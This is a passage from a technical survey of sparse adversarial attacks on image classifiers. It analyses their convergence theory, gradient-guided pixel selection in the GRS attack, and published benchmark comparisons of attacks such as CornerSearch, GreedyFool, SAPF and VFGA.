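Some of these methods provably approach a critical point, where no direction improves the objective to first order. Such a point may be a local minimum or just a flat spot. Zhu and colleagues cite a convergence result of this kind for nmAPG that holds under mild conditions and covers both the l0 penalty and the limits on each feature.

With the l0 norm, this guarantee is weak. A small change to a nonzero entry doesn't alter the count, so at a critical point the gradient of F with respect to that entry must be zero, unless the entry is at a limit. A zero entry can have any gradient, because even the smallest change to it adds the full penalty λ. The original image is therefore always a critical point, and so is the best choice of colours for almost any fixed set of pixels. A proximal step can leave some of these points because it isn't limited to infinitesimal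 changes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will end at a better one.

Suppose an attack on the three-pixel classifier minimises max(m, 0) plus 0.15 for every changed pixel. Turning only A white gives 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. Adding B or C raises the objective to 0.8, so A alone is a local minimum, although it doesn't cause an error. Turning B and C white instead gives 0 + 0.3 = 0.3, but an algorithm that converged to A alone would still satisfy the theorem's guarantee.

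Even the global minimum of a penalised objective need not be the sparsest attack. Many losses, including the cross-entropy loss that Zhu and colleagues use for targeted attacks, can still be lowered after the label has changed. If the loss in the example is m, B and C together give −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, while all three pixels give −0.6 + 0.45 = −0.15. The minimum therefore uses three pixels, although two are enough. A larger λ would fix this case but could prevent misclassification in another, which is why many attacks search over λ or adjust it as they run.

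The theorem also assumes a loss whose gradient changes gradually, whereas the gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. The homotopy attack adds steps that the theorem doesn't cover, such as the limit on new features. Zhu and colleagues warn that nmAPG may converge to a bad local minimum that isn't sparse, even from a sparse start.

Matyasko and Chau prefer proximal steps partly because the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T iterations, compared with 1/√T for simpler methods on penalties with sharp corners. Ignoring constants, reducing the error to 0.01 takes roughly 100 iterations at the first rate and 10,000 at the second. Both rates hold for convex problems, so they don't necessarily apply to a network's loss, which isn't convex.

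Reports differ on how well ADMM converges. According to its 2018 paper, the ADMM framework has a faster linear convergence rate than earlier iterative attacks. Fan and colleagues state that SAPF always converged in their experiments, but that theory can't guarantee this because gradient descent solves its inner problems only approximately. Zhu and colleagues describe SAPF's convergence as slow and sometimes unstable, especially at high sparsity. Both accounts of SAPF could be true, since it may converge reliably at one sparsity level but not at a stricter one.

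## Theory and controlled experiments on choosing pixels by gradient

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures how well the gradient predicts the effect of changing a pixel. It then introduces GRS (Gradient-guided Random Search), an attack whose design choices can be switched off one at a time to separate their effects. Comparing finished attacks such as sPGD and Sparse-RS doesn't show whether an attack picks good pixels, because they differ in several ways at once. Convergence theorems don't show this either.

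### Proposals and acceptance

Every fixed-budget attack has a rule for proposing a new state (k changed pixels and their colours) and a rule for accepting it. The table compares these rules for three attacks.

| Attack | Proposal | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| sPGD | Follows the gradient, with a random restart when stuck | Every step |
| Sparse-RS | Random swap with random corner colours | Only if the loss falls |
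| GRS | Random swap weighted by the gradient | Only if the margin falls |

The gradient predicts how changing any pixel not yet changed would affect the loss, but these predictions can be wrong. Computing the loss directly avoids this error but requires evaluating each candidate image separately.

### Why a full pixel change is not a small step

Suppose an attack has reached the image x′ and could change one more pixel. Let v be the change to the pixel's C colour channels, and let g be the gradient of the margin with respect to those channels at x′. To first order, the margin changes by g · v.

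This would be exact if the gradient stayed constant while the pixel changed. Assume instead that the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance. After a fraction t of the change, the pixel has moved a distance of t‖v‖, so the gradient differs from g by at most λt‖v‖. Adding up the possible error along the whole path gives

∫₀¹ λt‖v‖ · ‖v‖ dt = λ‖v‖²/2

Each channel can move by at most 1, so ‖v‖² is at most C, and therefore

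|true change − predicted change| ≤ λC/2

For a colour pixel, C = 3 and the error bound is 1.5λ. Suppose the gradient predicts that the margin will fall by 0.5. If λ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.3, so the margin falls by at least 0.2. If λ = 1, the error can be as large as 1.5, and the margin could rise by 1. Ranking two pixels is harder than judging one because both predictions can be wrong. If λ is the same for both, the order is certain only if the predicted falls differ by more than 3λ.

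Dense attacks stay much closer to the original image. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, give the usual CIFAR-10 budgets as 8/255 for the l-infinity norm and 0.5 for the l2 norm. Changing a single pixel from black to white has an l2 norm of √3 (about 1.73), more than three times the l2 budget for an entire image. The predicted effect of this change is about 32 times as large as that of changing each channel by 8/255, and the bound on the prediction's error is about 1,000 times as large because it grows with the square of the distance. A dense attack can also recompute the gradient after each small step and adjust its direction, whereas a swap changes the pixel in one step.

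The assumption about λ fails for ReLU networks, whose gradients can jump. For example, the margin could be 1 − 2 · max(0, x − 0.5), where x is the brightness of a pixel that starts at 0. The gradient is zero until x reaches 0.5 and −2 afterwards. Based on the gradient at x = 0, turning the pixel white should have no effect, but it lowers the margin by 1. No finite λ describes this function, because the gradient changes by 2 at a single point.

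*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* therefore treats λ as a rough measure of local smoothness and doesn't estimate it for any network. The bound explains how a prediction can fail and suggests what to measure, but it can't predict how often the gradient will rank pixels correctly on a particular model.

In one small network, the jumps in the gradient were close to the original images. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, trained a four-layer network on MNIST and computed how far any single pixel could move before a ReLU might switch on or off. Over 10,000 test images, the median distance was 0.0053 and the maximum 0.087. A change from black to white is 1, nearly 200 times the median. The most sensitive pixel in each image sets the distance, so most pixels could move further. Switching a ReLU may also change the gradient only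 slightly, so frequent switches don't prove that the gradient's predictions are poor.

### What greedy acceptance can do without the gradient

If the gradient contains no information about which pixels help, an attack has to rely on its acceptance rule. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* analyses this case with a simple model. Changing any helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount, and changing any other pixel has no effect. The model is additive, so a pixel's effect doesn't depend on which others have changed.

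In the paper's example, an image has 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are helpful. The attack changes 20 pixels at a time and succeeds once 10 of them are helpful.

The first case is a search that accepts every step and chooses its 20 pixels at random. There are 184,756 ways to pick 10 of the 20, and the chance that any given 10 are all helpful is at most (50/1,024)^10, or about 7.7 × 10^−14. Multiplying the two gives a chance of success of at most 1.4 × 10^−8 per step, or one success in about 7 × 10^7 steps. The exact chance is lower, at about 3.9 × 10^−9, or one in roughly 250 million.

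A greedy search swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps the swap only if the margin falls. If it already has j helpful pixels, a swap improves the margin only when it removes an unhelpful pixel and adds a helpful one. The chance of this is

p_j = (20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1,004

When the greedy search has no helpful pixels, each step has about a 5% chance of an improvement, so the first improvement takes 20.1 steps on average. With nine helpful pixels, the chance is about 2.2%, and the last improvement takes 44.5 steps on average. All ten improvements take about 300 steps in total. The greedy search needs far fewer steps than the blind search because it keeps each helpful pixel it finds, while the blind search has to draw all ten at once.

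Croce and colleagues had already derived the same kind of sum for Sparse-RS on a linear classifier with binary features, where additivity holds exactly. Their sum counts the steps until every changed pixel is among the helpful ones. With the numbers above, that would take about 2,070 steps, including 648 to find the last pixel. They expect the result to hold only approximately for a neural network, and only close to the original image.

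The example favours greedy acceptance because it assumes an additive model, in which a greedy search can't get stuck. A greedy search can get stuck on the three-pixel classifier in the earlier sections, because two of its pixels work as a pair. The measured swaps were nearly additive, which supports part of the assumption, but a swap is only one step of a long search. The figure of 7 × 10^7 is what accepting every step would require if the gradient were useless, so it doesn't apply to sPGD, which uses the gradient to choose pixels.

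### How well the gradient predicts

To find out how useful the gradient is, the researchers examined states that the search visited in its first 1,000 steps on 12 CIFAR-10 models and 5 ImageNet models. They used 64 images per state that the search had not yet broken, and compared the gradient's predictions with the true changes in the margin. They tested three uses of the gradient:

- **Ranking pixels to add.** The score is the predicted fall in the margin if the pixel takes its best colour. A channel with value x and derivative g contributes the larger of −g(1 − x) and gx. For example, a channel at 0.3 contributes 1.4 if its derivative is −2, because it can rise by 0.7, and 0.6 if its derivative is 2, because it can fall by 0.3.
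- **Ranking pixels to remove.** The score is the predicted rise in the margin if the pixel returns to its original colour. A low score marks a pixel that the attack can spare.
- **Choosing a colour.** The sign of each derivative shows whether to set that channel to 0 or 1, which selects one of the eight corners of the colour cube.

The table gives rank correlations for the first two uses. A value of 1 means the gradient ranks the pixels in the right order, 0 means it contains no information about the order, and a negative value means the ranking tends to be reversed. For colours, the table gives the share of pixels for which the gradient picked the best of the eight corners, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

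| Models | Ranking pixels to add | Ranking pixels to remove | Best colour chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.00 | 0.14 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, five l-infinity-robust | 0.22 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.37 | 26–33% |
| CIFAR-10, four l2-robust | 0.11 to 0.27 | 0.36 to 0.44 | 30–36% |
| CIFAR-10, two trained on sparse attacks | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 | 13% and 11% |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | −0.17 | 0.43 | 21% |
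| ImageNet, three robust convolutional networks | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.64 to 0.65 | 15–19% |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT transformer | 0.12 | 0.63 | 23% |

The gradient is a weak guide to which pixels to add. Even on the robust CIFAR-10 models, the correlation never exceeds 0.28. The gradient is a better guide to which pixels to remove, especially on ImageNet. The error bound doesn't explain this difference, because restoring a pixel changes the image as much as adding it does.

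According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the most reliable way to use the gradient at a single pixel is to take its sign. The sign does better than chance on every model except the two trained on sparse attacks, though its advantage is small on the robust ImageNet convolutional networks.

In theory, the sign should help. In each channel, the predicted advantage of the better endpoint over a random one is half the absolute value of the derivative. With derivatives of 2, −1 and 1, the total predicted advantage is 2. Errors in the two predictions can reduce this by up to λC, or 3λ for a colour pixel. The comparison involves only one pixel, so the attack doesn't have to determine whether that pixel is better than others.

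On some models, the gradient's predictions are least reliable for the additions it ranks highest. On a robust ImageNet ResNet-18, the gradient predicted that the top 0.1% of candidates would lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but they raised it by 0.020. The bottom 90% raised it by only 0.003, so the highest-ranked pixels were worse than ordinary ones. On an l-infinity-robust CIFAR-10 model, the top pixels lowered the margin, but by 0.072 instead of the predicted 0.461.

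### Models trained on sparse attacks

Both rankings are reversed on sAT and sTRADES, the two CIFAR-10 models trained on sparse perturbations from sPGD. Pixels that rank as promising tend to be poor choices, while those that rank as dispensable tend to matter.

Training may cause this by teaching a model to resist changes to the pixels that the gradient selects. Zhong and colleagues observed an extreme case when they trained models on only one step of sPGD. One such model classified 90.4% of images correctly under the one-step attack, compared with 77.5% of clean images. Its accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack was zero.

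To test whether the one-step attack had changed the pixels by the wrong amount, Zhong and colleagues scaled its perturbations down to between 10% and 80% of full strength. The model's accuracy never fell below 69.1%. The stronger attacks had also changed largely different pixels, so the researchers concluded that the one-step attack failed because it chose the wrong locations. They also found an unusually rough loss surface in these models, but they measured it over the network's parameters, so it isn't direct evidence about pixel rankings.

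A model can resist sparse attacks without this failure. Zhong and colleagues trained another model with soft labels, which spread some probability over the wrong classes, and with random noise on the training images. Its robust accuracy was 65.4% under Sparse-RS and 67.2% under the projected version of sPGD, so the gradient attack was almost as strong as the random search. On the original sAT model, robust accuracy under the two attacks differed by about 40 points. They didn't measure the pixel rankings, but the small gap suggests that the gradient is much less misleading on the newer model.

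### Following a ranking loosely

An attack can hedge against a bad ranking by turning it into probabilities. GRS rescales the scores so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then draws each pixel with a probability proportional to

e^(z/T)

where z is the rescaled score and T is the temperature. At T = 1, a pixel two standard deviations above the mean is 7.4 times as likely as an average pixel. At T = 4, it is only 1.6 times as likely. As T grows, the draw approaches a uniform one.

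*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* derives a lower limit on how often a greedy search accepts such proposals, compared with uniform ones. Let μ be the mean score of the moves that would lower the margin. The ratio of the acceptance rates is at least

exp(μ/T − log Z)

where Z is the average of e^(z/T) over all moves. If the scores follow a normal distribution, log Z = 1/(2T²), which gives these minimum ratios:

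| Mean score of helpful moves | T = 1 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ranking somewhat right) | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| −0.5 (ranking somewhat reversed) | 0.37 | 0.86 |

In this example, a reversed ranking can reduce the search's accepted moves by at most 14% at T = 4 and by up to 63% at T = 1.

The benefit of a good ranking also shrinks at a higher temperature. On an l-infinity-robust CIFAR-10 model, the researchers estimated that the search would accept 8.6% of single swaps at T = 1, 1.8% at T = 4 and 1.2% with uniform draws. On the sAT model, the order reversed, and the estimates were 1.1%, 2.7% and 2.8% respectively. Compared with uniform draws, T = 4 therefore loses most of the gain that T = 1 gives on the l-infinity-robust model, but avoids nearly all of the loss on sAT.

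The idea has a precedent in statistics, where Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, used gradients to propose changes to discrete data and the true function to accept or reject them. Their method samples from a probability distribution, so it sometimes accepts a change for the worse. They proved that the gradient-based proposals are at least exp(−LD²/2) times as efficient as proposals based on the exact effects, where L limits how fast the gradient changes and D is the length of the longest move. They measured efficiency by the spectral gap, a standard measure of how fast a sampler explores. The exponent has the same form as the error bound for a pixel, so this guarantee also weakens quickly as moves get longer.

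### The GRS algorithm

GRS starts from k random pixels with random colours. It then repeats these steps until the model makes an error or the iterations run out:

1. Set the number of pixels to swap, q, from the same shrinking schedule as Sparse-RS.
2. Draw q unchanged pixels to add, using their predicted gains and T = 4.
3. Draw q changed pixels to remove, favouring those with the smallest predicted cost and using T = 1.
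4. Give each new pixel the corner colour that the signs of its derivatives select.
5. Compute the margin and the gradient for the candidate image.
6. If the margin has fallen, keep the candidate. Otherwise, return to the previous state.

GRS uses a lower temperature for removals because the ranking of pixels to remove is often more reliable. It also keeps a tabu list, which excludes every pixel it has proposed to add or remove since the last accepted move. If too few pixels remain to add or to remove, it clears the list.

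The tabu list is necessary because a rejected proposal leaves the state, and therefore the scores, unchanged. Without the list, the search could keep proposing the same pixels. This risk is greatest on the robust ImageNet convolutional networks, where a few pixels have extreme scores. At T = 2, the draw would effectively cover only 2 of about 50,000 pixels. Even at T = 4, the top 1% of pixels receive 18–24% of the probability.

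### Which parts matter

The researchers removed one part of the attack at a time on five CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet models. The table shows how much each change raised the share of unbroken images, in percentage points. The last three rows start from an earlier version of GRS that draws removals at T = 4, has no tabu list and spends a quarter of its steps adjusting colours. Over all 13 CIFAR-10 configurations, this version and the current one each broke 256 images that the other missed, so they are equally strong on that dataset.

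| Change to the attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every step | 11.5 to 29.2 | 9.1 to 24.0 |
| Remove the tabu list | −0.3 to 4.0 | −0.1 to 2.0 |
| Don't use the gradient at all | 1.3 to 5.9 | not tested |
| Use random corner colours | 0.9 to 2.5 | not tested |
| Draw pixels uniformly | 0.5 to 1.3 | not tested |

Greedy acceptance matters far more than any other part of the search. On the CIFAR-10 models, accepting every step hurt the search more than ignoring the gradient completely. Using the gradient to choose colours helped more than using it to choose pixels, which fits the measurements. Choosing colours at random had a statistically significant effect on all five models, and drawing pixels uniformly had one on three. Computing the gradient from a different loss, or leaving out the colour adjustments, made no significant difference.

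Other gradient attacks may benefit less from greedy acceptance than GRS does in the first row of the table. On the standard ImageNet ResNet-50, the version of GRS that accepts every change failed on 27.3% of images, while the projected version of sPGD, which also accepts every change, failed on only 3.7%. One likely reason is that sPGD builds up its pixel scores over many iterations, while GRS draws new pixels almost at random each time and relies on the acceptance rule to discard the bad ones. A fairer test would add greedy acceptance to sPGD itself.

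Experiments on the ImageNet tuning images support following the gradient ranking only loosely when adding pixels. On two robust ResNet-50 models, lowering the temperature for additions from 4 to 1, which makes the choice follow the ranking more closely, raised the share of unbroken images from 7.4% to 13.0% on one and from 7.8% to 11.0% on the other. Drawing additions uniformly, which ignores the ranking, left 8.8% and 8.0% unbroken, fewer than at temperature 1.

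The researchers also compared the acceptance rate of proposals at T = 4 with that of Sparse-RS proposals. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the rate at T = 4 was 2.1 to 4.6 times that of Sparse-RS over the first 1,000 steps. On the three robust ImageNet convolutional networks, it was only 0.5 to 0.8 times that of Sparse-RS. The choice of pixels caused this lower rate on ImageNet, where the search accepted 20–55% fewer proposals than it did with uniformly drawn pixels and the same colours. Choosing colours by gradient raised the acceptance rate on these networks by 6–22%.

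These ImageNet results led the researchers to add the tabu list, lower the temperature for removals and drop the colour adjustments. Undoing all three changes raised the share of images the attack failed to break by 0.9 to 2.8 percentage points with a budget of 50 pixels, and by 3.5 to 5.7 points on the robust convolutional networks with a budget of 20.

### An unexplained result on sTRADES

On sTRADES, GRS broke 101 images that Sparse-RS missed, while Sparse-RS broke 33 that GRS missed. GRS did better even though no measurement of single moves showed an advantage from using the gradient. Both rankings are reversed, the colour choice is no better than chance, and the search accepts gradient-weighted proposals less often than random ones. On sAT, where the measurements look similar, the two attacks performed about equally well.

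*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does not settle this question. In its ablations, the colours, the weighted draws and the tabu list each made a significant difference on sTRADES, so the result is not due to luck in a single component.

Removing the tabu list raised the share of unbroken images on this model from 58.0% to 62.0%, the largest such effect on any model. But the earlier version of GRS, which had no tabu list, also left 58.0% unbroken. That version draws removals loosely, whereas GRS follows the removal ranking closely, which is harmful when the ranking is reversed. The researchers estimated that, with uniform additions, drawing removals at T = 1 halves the acceptance rate on this model, from 2.6% to 1.3%. The tabu list may limit that damage by forcing the search to try other pixels.

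This doesn't explain why the gradient helps at all. The earlier version left 61.8% of images unbroken when it ignored the gradient, 3.8 points more than when it used the gradient. The gradient may become more useful later in the search, but the measurements cover only the first 1,000 of 10,000 steps.

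## Comparisons published with each new attack

Most of the evidence on how sparse attacks compare comes from the papers that introduced them. Researchers compare their new attack with several older ones, and the new attack usually performs best on the measure they emphasise. These tests cover many more attacks than the controlled experiments do, and some attacks appear in several papers, so readers can check one paper's figures against another's.

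### Few pixels of any colour

Croce and Hein tested CornerSearch with untargeted attacks on a small convolutional network called Network in Network, using the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Changed pixels could take any colour, and CornerSearch could change at most 50 pixels per image.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST pixels, mean / median | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 pixels, mean / median |
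|---|---|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch | 97.4% | 9.2 / 7 | 99.6% | 2.8 / 2 |
| Pointwise, 10 restarts | 92.4% | 8.8 / 8 | 100% | 4.6 / 3 |
| SparseFool | 100% | 19.4 / 12 | 100% | 16.1 / 12 |
| Carlini–Wagner l0 | 87.9% | 46.0 / 44 | 100% | 16.6 / 11 |
| JSMA | 99.6% | 83.9 / 46 | 100% | 54.5 / 47 |

The means exclude failures, which favours CornerSearch, but too little to matter here. On MNIST, its mean would match SparseFool's only if the images it failed on needed about 400 pixels each. PGD₀ is missing from the table because it needs a fixed budget. In a separate test at ten budgets, it came close to CornerSearch on CIFAR-10 and was the strongest attack on MNIST at budgets of four pixels or more.

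On larger images, Croce and Hein attacked a ResNet-50 trained on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. When the attacks could change up to 100 pixels, CornerSearch succeeded on 64.0% of images, SparseFool on 49.4% and PGD₀ on 39.3%. SparseFool was about 55 times faster than CornerSearch. Without the 100-pixel limit, SparseFool succeeded on every image, changing a median of 101 pixels. With a limit of 1,000 pixels, CornerSearch succeeded on 93.3% of images, changing a median of 50 pixels.

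The test used only 89 images, so the three success rates correspond to 57, 44 and 35 images. SparseFool and PGD₀ differ by nine images. That difference would be significant in a paired test only if PGD₀ succeeded on no more than four images where SparseFool failed, and the paper's table doesn't give that number.

The ranking of the attacks also depended on how the model was trained. In tests on 500 MNIST images with a budget of 15 pixels, CornerSearch left no images correctly classified on a model trained against l-infinity attacks, while PGD₀ left 60%. On a model trained against l2 attacks, PGD₀ was stronger, leaving 34% correctly classified compared with 55.4% for CornerSearch.

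A year later, Dong and colleagues compared GreedyFool with SparseFool and PGD₀ on 5,000 ImageNet images. They attacked Inception-v3, a convolutional network used in many of these papers. The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks that could change pixels to any colour.

| Attack | 10 pixels | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 200 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyFool | 29.6% | 42.7% | 67.2% | 82.9% | 94.6% |
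| PGD₀ | 28.3% | 38.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 92.6% |
| SparseFool | 16.1% | 25.0% | 38.1% | 56.0% | 75.2% |

GreedyFool had a large advantage over SparseFool, needing a median of 27 pixels compared with 80.5, but it beat PGD₀ by only 1 to 6 percentage points. PGD₀ beat SparseFool by 23 points at 100 pixels in Dong and colleagues' test, whereas SparseFool beat PGD₀ by 10 points in Croce and Hein's. The two tests used different networks, classes and images. Croce and Hein also wrote their own version of SparseFool, while Dong and colleagues ran the official code.

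GreedyFool's advantage over PGD₀ was larger in targeted attacks on ImageNet. With a budget of 1,000 pixels, GreedyFool succeeded on 84.9% of images and PGD₀ on 64.2%. The targeted results were closer on CIFAR-10, at 67.5% for GreedyFool and 63.9% for PGD₀ with a budget of 20 pixels. PGD₀ did better in one untargeted CIFAR-10 test, where the budget was a single pixel, and Dong and colleagues attribute this to its restarts.

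GreedyFool was not well tuned for every setting. In targeted ImageNet attacks with 2,000 pixels, it succeeded on 93.8% of images when pixels could take any colour and on 95.9% when no value could change by more than 100/255. Any solution within that limit is also valid without it, so the unrestricted run must have missed some solutions. GreedyFool's step size is half the limit, so its steps were larger in the unrestricted run and may have been less precise.

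### Small changes to each feature

Many papers also limit how much each pixel can change, to make the changes harder to see. With a limit of 10/255, the median number of pixels changed on ImageNet rose from 27 to 222.5 for GreedyFool and from 80.5 to 615 for SparseFool.

Zhu and colleagues used a similar limit of 0.05, or about 13/255, to compare their homotopy attack with GreedyFool, SAPF and StrAttack, the ADMM-based attack designed for groups of pixels. On CIFAR-10, they attacked a small network with 80% accuracy, using 1,000 images and each of the nine wrong classes as the target. On ImageNet, they attacked Inception-v3 using 100 images with nine targets each. The table gives averages over all targets, and its l0 values count features. All four attacks had a 100% success rate on both datasets.

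| Dataset | Attack | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Homotopy | 165 | 7.96 | 0.580 | 0.049 | 22.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | GreedyFool | 289 | 10.04 | 0.606 | 0.049 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | SAPF | 518 | 7.49 | 0.362 | 0.051 | 100.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | StrAttack | 546 | 8.27 | 0.501 | 0.054 | 142.65 |
| ImageNet | Homotopy | 2,706 | 111.70 | 2.134 | 0.049 | 516.57 |
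| ImageNet | GreedyFool | 10,837 | 290.85 | 3.176 | 0.049 | 71.49 |
| ImageNet | SAPF | 54,743 | 117.49 | 0.980 | 0.054 | 1,589.54 |
| ImageNet | StrAttack | 55,410 | 136.31 | 1.144 | 0.056 | 2,242.78 |

The homotopy attack changed 42.91% fewer features than GreedyFool on CIFAR-10 and 75.03% fewer on ImageNet. It took 53 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 7 times as long on ImageNet. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it changed 72 features and GreedyFool changed 116. On ImageNet, it changed 387 and GreedyFool changed 1,128.

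SAPF had the lowest l2 norm because it made many small changes. The three attacks rank in the same order on ImageNet whether they are compared by l0 or by effective support, which gives little weight to tiny changes. The averages in the table give an effective support of about 2,700 for the homotopy attack, 8,400 for GreedyFool and 14,400 for SAPF.

The comparison with GreedyFool is the more informative because both attacks enforce the same limit on each change, but part of the difference in sparsity may come from GreedyFool's distortion map, which rules out some pixels.

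SAPF's feature count is less informative about the attack. SAPF takes the number of features as an input and does not limit the size of each change, so Zhu and colleagues adjusted its settings until the largest change averaged about 0.05. SAPF reaches that size by spreading the perturbation over more features. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) did the reverse in *AutoAdversary*, which introduced an attack that uses a small neural network to produce the mask. They set SAPF's feature count to match their own attack's and let the size of the changes vary.

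In that test, with random target classes and a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-10, SAPF changed 322 features and GreedyFool changed 486. But SAPF's largest change averaged 0.085, compared with 0.031 for GreedyFool. SAPF therefore looks much less sparse than GreedyFool in one paper and sparser in the other, depending on which quantity the testers held fixed. AutoAdversary changed 320 features with a largest change of 0.031, so it was sparser than GreedyFool under the same limit.

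Zhu and colleagues also repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments on a ResNet-18 with 93% accuracy. GreedyFool's average in targeted attacks rose from 289 to 668 features, and the homotopy attack's rose from 165 to 248. They conclude that their attack's advantage over greedy methods grows as networks get stronger. This could be true, but two networks are too few to establish a trend, and these two differ in design as well as accuracy.

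Fan and colleagues tested SAPF on a CIFAR-10 model trained against l-infinity attacks, using targeted attacks on the 752 images that the model classified correctly. SAPF and the Carlini–Wagner attack both succeeded every time, with SAPF changing 563 features and Carlini–Wagner changing 607. The two attacks differed more in the size of their changes. SAPF's had an l1 norm of 36.5, an l2 norm of 2.03 and a largest change of 0.384, compared with 77.2, 4.75 and 0.731 for Carlini–Wagner. StrAttack succeeded only 51.7% of the time and changed 1,767 features.

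### Seconds per image

Fan and colleagues also published running times for seven attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, seconds | ImageNet, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ with a limit on each change | 0.19 | 1.46 |
| SparseFool | 0.54 | 16.56 |
| CornerSearch | 1.23 | 464.41 |
| One-pixel attack | 3.33 | 217.22 |
| Carlini–Wagner l0 | 11.33 | 318.89 |
| SAPF | 63.19 | 1,138.89 |
| StrAttack | 79.71 | 1,443.12 |

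The slowest attack took about 420 times as long as the fastest on CIFAR-10 and nearly 1,000 times as long on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, only the three slowest attacks reached 100% success, and on ImageNet, the one-pixel attack and CornerSearch failed on most images. Larger images slow CornerSearch the most because it tries every pixel. It took 378 times as long on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, while SAPF took 18 times as long.

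Optimisation-based attacks are among both the fastest and the slowest in this table, so an attack's family alone doesn't determine its speed. PGD₀ runs a short series of gradient steps, whereas SAPF and StrAttack repeat long optimisations with different weights.

Other papers report very different times for several of these attacks. The next table compares the CIFAR-10 figures from the papers that introduced SAPF, GreedyFool, the homotopy attack and AutoAdversary.

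| Attack | SAPF tests | GreedyFool tests | Homotopy tests | AutoAdversary tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyFool | – | 0.11 | 0.43 | 2.24 |
| PGD₀ | 0.19 | 0.17 | – | 0.49 |
| SparseFool | 0.54 | 0.29 | – | – |
| JSMA | – | 1.19 | – | 151.16 |
| Carlini–Wagner l0 | 11.33 | – | – | 33.47 |
| SAPF | 63.19 | – | 100.15 | 395.87 |
| StrAttack | 79.71 | – | 142.65 | – |

GreedyFool's time varies by a factor of 20 and JSMA's by a factor of 127, partly because of hardware and partly because of the task. Dong and colleagues timed GreedyFool alongside SparseFool, which can't run targeted attacks, so their figures are presumably for untargeted attacks. Li and colleagues ran targeted attacks with a limit of 8/255, under which GreedyFool had to change hundreds of features. An attack that adds one or a few pixels at a time takes longer when it needs more of them.

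The ratio between two attacks' running times varies less from paper to paper than the times themselves. SAPF took 233 times as long as GreedyFool in the homotopy tests and 177 times as long in the AutoAdversary tests, although the two papers' times for GreedyFool differ by a factor of five. Both papers therefore support the conclusion that GreedyFool is much faster than SAPF on CIFAR-10.

### VFGA's speed claims

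Césaire and colleagues measured how much computation VFGA needs by counting passes through the network. They ran untargeted attacks on a ResNet-18 with every correctly classified CIFAR-10 test image, and on Inception-v3 with 6,000 ImageNet images. Every attack in their table succeeded 100% of the time, except SparseFool on CIFAR-10, which succeeded 99.3% of the time.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 features, mean / median | CIFAR-10 passes | ImageNet features, mean / median | ImageNet passes |
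|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brendel–Bethge | 8.3 / 8 | 1,927 | 44.0 / 37 | 5,602 |
| GreedyFool | – | – | 86.1 / 79 | 617 |
| VFGA | 17.0 / 11 | 99 | 198.3 / 64 | 1,133 |
| Sparse-RS | 29.8 / 30 | 49 | 297.1 / 300 | 358 |
| SparseFool | 36.5 / 9 | 520 | 348.2 / 167.5 | 2,531 |

Césaire and colleagues claim that VFGA is faster than SparseFool and needs about a twentieth of the Brendel–Bethge attack's passes on CIFAR-10 and a fifth on ImageNet. The table supports these claims, but it apparently counts candidates run in the same batch as fewer passes, which favours VFGA over attacks that can't batch their work. VFGA tests 20 candidates for each feature it changes, so changing 17 features should take at least 340 passes, not the 99 reported.

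The VFGA paper describes its attack as much less complex than GreedyFool because GreedyFool has to train a distortion map for each new dataset. On ImageNet, where a trained map was already available, GreedyFool used about half as many passes per image as VFGA. It also changed fewer pixels on average, although VFGA had the lower median.

The comparison with Sparse-RS depends even more on the measure. Sparse-RS always uses its full budget, so Césaire and colleagues searched for a single budget large enough to break every image. This search took hours on CIFAR-10 and days on ImageNet, which they count against Sparse-RS. A tester who only wants to know whether a model withstands ten changed pixels wouldn't need the search.

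Sparse-RS needed at most ten pixels, or 30 features, per image on CIFAR-10, while VFGA needed 285 features on its hardest image. VFGA had the lower mean and median because it stops early on easy images, but Sparse-RS needed far fewer features on the hard ones. Sparse-RS also had the higher success rate at small budgets, and VFGA caught up only at about 105 features.

In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, Sparse-RS also had the lower mean and median number of changed features. It changed 89 features on average, compared with 641 for the usual version of VFGA and 154 for a version that tests ten times as many candidates. On ImageNet, VFGA had the lower mean on Inception-v3, at 2,149 features compared with 2,899 for Sparse-RS, but the two means were nearly equal on VGG-16.

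### Current results: GSA-SCAD and ATOS

The current figures for GSA-SCAD, the Gradual Sparse Attack with the SCAD penalty, come from the 2025 paper that introduced ATOS. Heshmati and colleagues compared GSA-SCAD and PGD₀ with two versions of ATOS, one that minimises the number of changed features and one that minimises the number of changed pixels. They attacked all correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images on a small convolutional network, and 1,000 ImageNet images on a ResNet-152 and a vision transformer. They did not limit the size of the changes.

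Each cell gives the average number of changed pixels, then the average number of changed features. In the "hardest" columns, the target is the class to which the model assigns the lowest confidence.

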